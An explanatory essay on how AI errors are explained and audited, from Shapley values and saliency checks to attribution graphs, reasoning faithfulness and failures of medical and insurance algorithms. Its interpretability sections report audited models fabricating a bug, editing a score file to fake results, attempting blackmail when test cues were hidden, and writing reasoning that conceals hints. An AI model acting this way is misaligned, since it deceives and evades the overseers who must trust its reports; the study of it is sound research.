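The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others take their values from reference cases, such as past applicants. The second bracket is the change in that average when i also takes the applicant's value. The first bracket weights these changes so that φᵢ is the average change over all the orders in which someone could fill in the form.

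A hypothetical model has only two inputs, income and missed payments, and an average output of 0.30. Setting only income to one applicant's value raises the average to 0.40, setting only missed payments to her value raises it to 0.60, and setting both gives an output of 0.794.

| Order | Income adds | Missed payments add |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.100 | 0.794 − 0.40 = 0.394 |
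| Missed payments first | 0.794 − 0.60 = 0.194 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.300 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.147 | 0.347 |

The two Shapley values add up to 0.494, the difference between her score and the average. With 50 inputs, the formula for each value covers more than 500 trillion sets of the other inputs, so programs estimate the values from a sample of those sets.

If the applicant had had an ordinary income, the score would have fallen by 0.194 on average, to 0.60, which is more than the 0.147 the formula attributes to income. The figures differ because low income and missed payments together raise the score by 0.094 more than their separate effects would, and the formula splits this extra amount equally between them. A method that filled in each input alone would attribute 0.100 to income, and a method that removed each input from the completed form would attribute 0.194 to it. All three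 figures are correct, but they measure different things.

Data scientists often find that different methods give conflicting explanations of a model's output. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues interviewed practitioners, and 84 per cent said they came across such conflicts in their day-to-day work. The paper calls for measures that would show which explanation to trust. Until such measures exist, a bank that has to give reasons for a refusal could pick the method whose explanation suits it.

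### Maps that survive scrambled weights

For images, feature attribution usually produces a saliency map, which shades each pixel by its influence on the output. Such a map should depend on what the network has learned. For the formula f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, the simplest explanation is the pair of weights, because each weight is the rate at which the output changes with its input. Changing the weights therefore changes the explanation.

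In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, either one layer at a time or throughout the network, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on randomly labeled images, so that the networks could learn nothing true about what the images showed. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed. The others produced maps that looked much the same whether or not the network had learned anything, although numerical comparisons sometimes revealed differences that were not visible.

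Some of these failures may be due to the choice of pictures. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, a map that traces the digit will look reasonable whatever the network has learned. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures of several objects, only one of which determined the label. Even guided backpropagation, which had done badly in the original tests, highlighted the right object in these pictures and gave a visibly different map for a random network. But the paper also notes that in general nobody knows what the correct map is, so an investigator cannot tell from a map's appearance whether it describes the model or only the picture.

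### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

Even a correctly calculated attribution may not answer the applicant's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) examines methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output, as they do in the loan example. It is linear if its attribution for the sum of two models equals the sum of its attributions for each. Shapley values have both properties. The theorem also assumes a family of models flexible enough to behave one way near a particular applicant and quite differently elsewhere, as large neural networks can.

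Under these assumptions, the family contains a model for every combination of an attribution score for income and a pattern in how the output changes when the applicant's income changes slightly.

Two models that use only income could both have an average output of 0.30 and both give 0.794 to a person who earns €24,000. A small pay rise could still lower that person's score in one model and raise it in the other. Because income is the only input, completeness alone fixes its attribution at 0.494 in both models, which is the person's score minus the average. An applicant therefore cannot learn from the attribution whether earning more would help. Bilodeau and colleagues write that a test that uses only the attribution can do no better than random guessing at telling such models apart.

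The theorem proves that such models exist, but not that banks use them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a separate impossibility result for much simpler functions, in which a single group of inputs is correlated. It proposes scoring groups of inputs instead of individual inputs. For the applicant, that could mean reporting the joint effect of her income and missed payments without dividing it between them.

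The investigator can avoid the problem by entering a different income and running the model again. This tests the cause directly, but she has to decide which inputs to change, and 50 inputs form 1,225 possible pairs. Attribution can help her choose. *Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using XAI* (2024) describes this use in large production models that predict how people will engage with online content. Engineers detect a problem by comparing predictions with actual clicks, then use attribution to help identify the inputs responsible. They can then check whether the data for those inputs are faulty.

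### Tracing the steps inside a language model

To repair a model, an engineer also needs to know what happens between input and output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried to find this out for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight commercial model at the time. This was difficult because a single unit in such a network usually responds to many unrelated things.

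They therefore built a more readable substitute, using a method described in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a second network to reproduce the output of most of the original's units. It has 30 million parts, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers call these parts features, but unlike the features in feature attribution, they are not inputs. Many respond to one recognisable thing, such as the state of Texas, and the researchers labelled them by reading texts that activated them.

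For each prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly every active feature raised or lowered the others and the final output. They drew these influences as arrows between features in an attribution graph, then removed the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand. Where the substitute model's calculation differed from the original model's, they added the difference as an error term, which nobody can interpret.

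The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppressed or boosted the matching activity in Claude and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had one path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, Claude's answer changed to Sacramento.

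### Why a model invents facts about half-familiar names

The same method helps explain why language models invent facts. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could not find a record of him. The graph contained a group of features that lead to such refusals and appear to be active by default when a user asks a question. For the basketball player Michael Jordan, features that respond to well-known names suppressed the refusal, and the model answered correctly.

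Names between these extremes can cause errors. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. His name had activated several of the features for well-known names, though more weakly than Jordan's had. That was enough to prevent a refusal, but the model had no correct title to give.

Lindsey and colleagues then tested this explanation by changing the suspected cause. When they boosted the well-known-name features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they strongly suppressed those features in the question about Karpathy, the model eventually declined to answer. These results support the explanation, but the changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Boosting the features for unknown names also did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan.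 The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their graph identifies a step at which the model makes a particular guess instead of declining, which is compatible with Kalai and colleagues' argument that tests that reward guessing help explain why training produces a model that guesses.

A model's description of how it works can be wrong. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used two paths at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and that it learned to do addition separately. Its explanation was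 false even though its answer was right, much as the shoppers gave false explanations for their choice of stockings.

The researchers also gave the model a medical prompt, which described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model chose visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never mentioned the condition. When the researchers suppressed those features, the most likely answer became decreased appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder and bile duct disorders that the model had also represented. In another case, about a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, they could not tell from the graph whether the model was weighing up two diagnoses. They warn that these simple textbook cases do not justify trusting a model's medical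 answers without an expert.

The researchers estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does. The method traces the features that were active, so it generally cannot show why a feature that should have been active was not. In one example, a user disguised a request for instructions to make a weapon. The model began to comply before it refused, and the graph did not show why it had not refused sooner. The researchers had to compare several graphs and then run another experiment to develop an explanation. An investigator trying to find out why a bank's model did not respond to a warning sign could face the same difficulty.

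### Reading words that the model has not produced

Attribution graphs also take skill to read. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that such tools "don't speak for themselves". In 2026 the company published two methods that turn a model's internal activity into words.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July, Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens. A language model processes text in layers, each of which updates a list of numbers, h. The lens estimates which words a given h makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text:

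J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

J measures how a small change in h alters the list in the final layer, at the same position or a later one, averaged over 1,000 sample texts. W is the model's own table that converts that final list into a score for every token. Norm rescales the list, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researcher then reads the highest-scoring words.

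Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens gave "Soccer" a high score. When they replaced the internal direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model named rugby. They repeated the experiment with many other concepts, splitting each concept's internal representation into a part the lens can express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, but swapping it put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the smaller part with the brain activity that people can describe and use deliberately.

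The researchers also applied the lens to misbehaviour they found while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In an internal session with Anthropic's coding tool, the model failed to find a bug in the core of an operating system, so it inserted a fabricated one to present as a discovery. The word "fake" scored highly as the model wrote that it would "add" the bug, before its text contained any word related to deception. In another case, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. As it entered the false values, the lens showed "manipulation".

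These readings are correlations. They show that the model represented something related to fakery at the time, but the researchers did not test whether removing that representation would have stopped the fabrication. They ran that kind of test in only one of their six audit scenarios, using Sonnet 4.5. In that scenario, the model read invented company emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The lens showed words such as "fictional", and the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed the words that marked the scenario as artificial, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Part of its good behaviour therefore depended on signs that it was in a test.

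The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the model's layers. Gurnee and colleagues add that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the part of the model that the lens can read. Outsiders can at least try the method, since Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model.

Anthropic's other method, from May, trains two language models. One translates a list of internal numbers into an English description, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from that description. Researchers also used this method in the audit of Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that they checked the audit findings by independent methods, and that automated investigators with the tool did better than those without it at examining a model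 trained to misbehave.

Readers can follow a fluent description more easily than a graph, but they are also more likely to believe it when it is wrong. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the numbers, and a description could do that while including false details. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, an outside commentary, notes that the descriptions can contain false claims and that they depend on the layer examined. It accepts that editing a description changed the model's output in specific examples, which is evidence of causation only in those examples.

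### Whether written reasoning mentions the cause

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so an investigator could simply read it. To find out whether the reasoning mentions what determined the answer, researchers plant a cause. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the answer switches to that option, they check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint:

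faithfulness rate = (switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switched answers)

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so detail was not evidence of honesty. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints used them more, but their reasoning mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

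Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models and found 10,276 switched answers. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them, ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for a recent DeepSeek model. Model size made little difference, but the kind of hint mattered a great deal. The rate was 79.4 per cent when the hint supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9 per cent when it supposedly came from a Stanford professor, and 35.5 per cent when the prompt falsely claimed that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation.

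The measured rate also varies between studies. For DeepSeek-R1, Chen and colleagues found 39 per cent, Young 74.8 per cent, and Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, 59 per cent. Young used more explicit hints than Chen and colleagues and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Even on the same answers, his two ways of classifying the reasoning gave overall rates of 69.7 and 82.6 per cent. Comparisons within one study are safer. Chua and Evans found a rate of only 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without special training in reasoning, which suggests that such training raises the rate.

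A person who sees only a model's final answer learns much less than one who also sees its reasoning, so a bank that kept only the answers would lose the better evidence. In a rougher keyword count, Young found a reference to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

These experiments may overstate how well written reasoning explains errors, because the researchers knew which cause to look for. After a real error, an investigator doesn't know what the reasoning has left out. But Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that written reasoning can still help people monitor a model even if it does not fully match the internal calculation. If a model writes out a plan to cheat, an overseer can act on it, although the absence of such a plan is only weak evidence that the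 model isn't cheating. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was putting significantly more computing power into monitoring its models' written reasoning so that it could step in sooner when they misbehaved.

Looking inside a model can sometimes show that its account of its reasoning is false. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that a person had got 4. The model could not calculate the cosine, but its written steps gave the value as 0.8. The attribution graph showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written steps changed to match. When the problem used the square root of 0.64 instead, the graph matched the written calculation, and a wrong suggestion did not change the result. The researchers had a good idea of what they would find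 in these problems, but someone investigating a real error would not.

### Faults in systems that people were using

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) gave an unusually full explanation of a fault in a widely used product. Its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The first clue came from usage records. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, so a Nerdy response averaged about 78 times as many as a response without that personality.

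The company then compared the model's training outputs for the same task that did and did not mention the creatures. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style had given higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2 per cent of the datasets examined. As mentions increased under the Nerdy instructions, they increased in nearly the same proportion without those instructions. A search of the data for GPT-5.5's further training found many more examples, so the habit could have passed from one model to the next through model-generated text.

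This is strong evidence of a cause, but OpenAI doesn't report the direct test, which would be to train the same model with and without the reward. It removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. For its coding tool, the company added an instruction to suppress them. OpenAI's account describes comparing outputs and searching data, but doesn't mention examining the model's internal activity.

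| Investigation | What investigators found | Strength of the evidence | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal predictions, in *Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using XAI* | Inputs linked to the anomaly | Correlation, until engineers check the data | In use |
| Invented paper title, by Lindsey and colleagues | A half-familiar name held back a refusal | Intervention, which confirmed part of the mechanism | On sale, with prompts that researchers chose |
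| Cosine problem, by Lindsey and colleagues | Written steps came from the suggested answer | Intervention | On sale, with an artificial prompt |
| Fabricated bug, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* | The model represented "fake" as it acted | Correlation | Under audit before release |
| Creature metaphors, by OpenAI | A reward favoured them | Several correlations that agree | In use |

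In any of these cases, a model's written reasoning would be only a plausible explanation of the error until someone tested it by changing the stated cause and running the model again.

Both faults in systems already in use affected many outputs, so engineers could compare affected outputs with unaffected ones. The wrongly refused applicant is a single case, and the bank cannot make the same comparison because it does not know which of its other refusals were wrong.

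## Whether outsiders can find errors in medical systems

A hospital can often learn which predictions were wrong, because a patient whom a model rates as healthy may still fall ill. Anyone with both the predictions and the patients' later records can count the mistakes, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. Independent researchers have done this with three widely used systems and found a serious error in each, but only after the systems had been in use for years.

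### A flu estimate that ran high for two years

Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008, used people's searches to estimate what share of visits to US doctors were for flu-like illness. Google designed it to match figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, whose reports usually appear about two weeks late. Google tested 450 million mathematical models to choose the search terms, and Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier gave this as an example of analysis on a scale that people cannot grasp.

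Using only Google's published flu estimates and the CDC's reports, *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) showed that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and at one point were more than double the CDC's figure. Google had never documented the 45 search terms it used. Its average error was 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for a simple projection from the CDC's earlier reports and 0.23 for the two methods combined.

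The researchers were less sure of the cause. Google's engineers originally compared 50 million search terms with only 1,152 data points. If one unrelated term in a million matched the flu figures by luck, about 50 would. The engineers removed some obvious coincidences by hand, such as searches about high school basketball, which also peak in winter. The first version missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual flu season.

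Lazer and colleagues suspected that changes to Google's search engine caused the later errors. In 2011 Google began to suggest additional searches, and in 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Either change could increase flu searches without any increase in flu. Outsiders could see the errors, but they could not test this explanation without the list of search terms, which Google kept secret.

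*Nature* reported the doubling in February 2013, more than four years after the launch. Google announced changes that October, but "Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick", a follow-up by the same researchers, still found problems in the next season's estimates. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many US health systems use commercial software to choose which patients with complex illnesses are offered extra nurses and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied one such program at a large academic hospital. They had unusually good access, since the hospital's data included the program's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later health. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they finished the analysis.

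The program did not use race as an input. Yet among patients at the score that led to automatic selection for extra care, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. When the researchers simulated a selection that gave equally sick patients the same chance of a place, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The error arose because the developers had chosen to predict the cost of a patient's care. US health systems spend about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The program predicted cost with nearly equal accuracy for both groups, so comparing its predictions with actual costs would not have revealed the error, however many patients were included.

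The researchers confirmed the explanation by training new models on the same kind of data to predict different things. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of those with the highest scores in the model that predicted cost, and 26.7 per cent in the model that predicted chronic conditions. This experiment tested the suspected cause without requiring anyone to interpret the original program's parameters.

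Doctors reviewed many of the program's suggestions but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who finally enrolled, and would have made up 18.3 per cent if the hospital had chosen at random among people with the same scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the figure to 26.9 per cent.

The hospital's data went back to 2013, so the program had been scoring patients for about six years when the study appeared. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. In a joint test, predicting a mixture of health and cost reduced the bias by 84 per cent. Obermeyer and colleagues hoped that a future version would include the change, but did not report that hospitals had received it.

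### A sepsis alarm at Michigan Medicine

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save a patient's life. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies medical records software to many US hospitals, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. They worked there, and the hospital used the software, so they could compare the model's scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays.

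Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, and the model failed to flag 1,709 of them. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it caught, was 33 per cent. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18 per cent of the total, but only about 12 per cent of these patients had sepsis. Even if staff had responded only to the first alert for each patient, they would have had to assess eight patients to find one case. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis, or 7 per cent of all sepsis cases, who had not received antibiotics in time and for whom an alert could have been most useful.

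The chance that Epic's sepsis model scored a patient with sepsis above one without it was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. In Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the company replied that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning hospitals must do before using the model, and that their alert threshold suited a rapid response team that wanted to flag many possible cases. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more cases, and the 0.63 figure does not depend on the threshold.

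Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying that its customers' administrators could see the full formula. The first version was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, so hospitals could apparently have read it all along, though patients and researchers without a hospital's access could not.

Better evidence for the model comes from a trial at a different hospital system, which staff there describe in AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes*. They randomly assigned about 600 emergency patients to standard care with or without Epic's warning system, which also notified pharmacists. Patients whose care included the warnings received antibiotics sooner. The trial tested the alerts together with a new way of working, and a mediocre ranking of patients may still help if staff respond to it quickly.

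### Whether the hospital's records were to blame

Santoro (2026) argues in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?* that Michigan's records were at fault, not the sepsis model. In this account, the records were incomplete and inconsistent, staff entered key results late or where the model could not read them, and a doctor using the same records would have had the same problem. If this is right, the hospital should have repaired its records, and a better model would not have helped much.

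Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan research, blamed the model's inaccuracy on how Epic developed it. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explains that the developers identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. They also dated the onset of sepsis to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases doctors would recognise and when.

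A later study supports Singh. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes an analysis of 77,000 adults. The model ranked patients correctly 87 per cent of the time over a whole hospital stay, but only 62 per cent of the time before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53 per cent before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, which is barely better than chance. Epic's director of nursing told Healthcare IT News that the model's 50 inputs included medication orders (*Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*). The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, which would be useless as an early warning even if recorded perfectly.

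The best test of Santoro's claim comes from the second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients at four health systems, including Michigan's (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The new version had a 0.82 to 0.92 chance of ranking a pair of patients correctly, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It did better at every site and on every measure. If poor records had been the main obstacle, changing the model should not have made so much difference.

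Santoro may still be partly right. Each hospital had tuned the new version on its own past records, which may have adapted the model to local recording habits. Missing information also still matters. At Michigan, the researchers had to exclude 30 per cent of the sepsis cases because these patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival, before they had a blood count that the new version could use. Another site had to exclude 10 per cent. The mix of patients may also affect performance. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that, in a study of nine hospitals, the first version did worse where cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

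The new version is also harder to interpret than the old one because it combines many decision trees. Its success is not evidence that complexity helps, since Epic changed the definition of sepsis at the same time. False alarms also remained a problem, as staff would have to assess or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed in the next 12 hours.

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that it had begun work on the new version in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study appeared. The study therefore cannot have prompted the work, though it may have influenced the result. Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

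### Doctors who see a wrong answer

A doctor might notice a model's mistakes in individual cases, even if nobody has tested the model in advance. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. They showed 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with sudden breathing failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Without a model, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0 per cent of the time.

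Some clinicians then saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and some saw predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a saliency map of the X-ray as an explanation.

| Model | Change in accuracy without explanation | Change in accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
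| Standard | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

The biased model did about four times as much harm as the standard model did good. On these figures, a hospital that used models without explanations would gain on balance only if the models were sound in at least four cases out of five. The explanations of the biased predictions often highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have revealed the bias. Yet the explanations reduced the harm by only about two points, which could easily be due to chance. This is evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should cast doubt on it.

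Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam had predicted this problem in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021. They wrote that a saliency map shows which part of an image influenced a model's output, but not which feature in that part mattered. A bright patch over a lung may cover diseased tissue, a normal blood vessel and the edge of the heart, and a doctor will tend to assume that the model used whatever the doctor would have used. The explanation then makes the doctor more confident without good reason. They concluded that hospitals should not rely on such explanations for decisions about individual patients, and should demand thorough testing in many settings.

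Sandeep Reddy replied in the same journal that doctors and patients still need some account of how a system works if they are to trust it. A stronger reply is that explanations can help find faults that testing can miss, such as the COVID-19 models' reliance on markings at the edges of X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues were looking for a fault across many scans and could edit the images to check. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that use of explanations, but the doctors in Jabbour's study had one patient at a time and no way to test what they suspected.

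### Trials in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent trial is much more favourable to AI. Swedish researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with an AI system. The system sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas. In 2025 they reported that screening with AI detected 29 per cent more cancers and needed 44 per cent fewer readings.

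The final results, which *The Lancet* published in January 2026, counted interval cancers (those that come to light between screenings), because the number of cancers found does not show how many were missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a difference small enough to be chance. So the AI group did at least about as well, with far less work for radiologists. Researchers could establish this without explaining how the model works, which supports London's argument for judging medical AI by prospective trials. The result applies to one system in one country's screening programme, with radiologists still reading every scan.

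Other studies suggest that people become worse at checking. In a 2025 preprint, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from a language model. All the doctors had taken 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for those whose advice had no planted errors.

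Relying on AI may also weaken doctors' skills when they work without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the centres may explain some of the fall. Zittrain worries that institutions will lose the people who could check a machine. If the effect is real, those people may lose some of that ability even if they keep their jobs.

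### What the regulator's files disclose

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the medical devices with AI that it has authorised, which outsiders can consult without access to a hospital's records. The list had more than 1,200 devices by mid-2025, and the FDA also publishes a summary of the evidence for most of them. In a 2025 paper in *JAMA Network Open*, Daniel Windecker and colleagues examined the files for 903 devices. They found a clinical performance study reported in only 505 of the files (56 per cent), and a statement that there had been no such study in about a quarter.

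Of those 505 devices, 41 had a prospective study and 12 had a randomised one. Fewer than a third of the files gave results by sex, and fewer than a quarter by age. A reader of a file without results by sex could not have found a difference in accuracy between men and women, let alone a difference between Black and white patients like the one Obermeyer and colleagues found.

The gaps are partly due to the law. Most of these devices reach the market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which often requires no new clinical trial. The FDA may also see more evidence than it publishes, so a device with little public evidence may still have been tested.

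Outsiders can also use the FDA's recall notices. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, Branden Lee and colleagues matched 950 authorised devices to the notices and found that 60 had been recalled, 182 times in total. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without a reported clinical study were more likely to be recalled. But recalls cover only the faults that somebody noticed, and many concern ordinary software problems rather than a model's predictions.

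Neither source would have helped with the sepsis model or the care-management program, because the FDA had not authorised either. The agency does not treat software for running a health programme as a medical device, and the law exempts some software that advises doctors. The programs that insurers use to decide what care to pay for also do not need FDA authorisation.

### Insurers' coverage algorithms

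Most of what the public knows about those programs comes from lawsuits, journalists and a Senate inquiry. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, in Minnesota. They allege that the company used a program called nH Predict to cut off payment for nursing home care, overruling the patients' doctors. The program estimates how long a patient's care will last by comparing the patient with past patients. A similar suit against another insurer, Humana, followed a month later.

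The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth claim that the program has an error rate of over 90 per cent, because over 90 per cent of the denials that patients appealed were overturned. Even if that figure is accurate, it can't be applied to all denials, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. The health research organisation KFF reported 2023 figures for all of Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of public insurance for older people. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of refusals to approve care in advance, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of those. Appeals therefore identified about 10 per cent of all refusals as at least partly wrong, while 88 per cent were never appealed. These figures cover refusals by people as well as by programs.

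UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is only a guide and that it does not use the program to make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the families' claims, largely because Medicare law overrides them, but let the families argue that the company had broken its contracts, which promised decisions by doctors and other clinical staff. The judge did not rule on how accurate the program is or how far employees followed it.

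A suit against the insurer Cigna concerns a simpler program, which compares a diagnosis with a list of approved treatments. Citing company records, ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used it to refuse over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputes this and says the program uses no AI. If the average is right, the doctors cannot have checked the claims, and the fault lies in how the company arranged their work.

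The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained documents from UnitedHealth and two other insurers, and found in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022, while the company was automating more of the process. This does not establish why the rate rose. To show that a program wrongly refused care, someone would have to compare its predictions with what the patients needed, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the hospital's data. Insurers hold the predictions, and families can obtain them only through the courts.

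## Whether human approval catches errors in military systems

Armed forces can usually keep their systems' predictions secret, unlike insurers, which a court can order to hand over theirs. They may also never learn which of their decisions were wrong. An army that bombs a building may not know who was inside, whereas a hospital eventually finds out whether a patient had sepsis. Officials who defend these systems point to the people who approve each strike. TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'* quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, as promising that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. Human approval catches errors only if the people giving it can recognise a wrong recommendation.

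### From a camera to a list of targets

Most of the AI that armed forces use to choose targets is in decision support systems, which recommend or rank options and leave the formal decision to a person. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths in war, identifies six stages where AI can be used: data collection, surveillance, identification, target selection, the strike and damage assessment.

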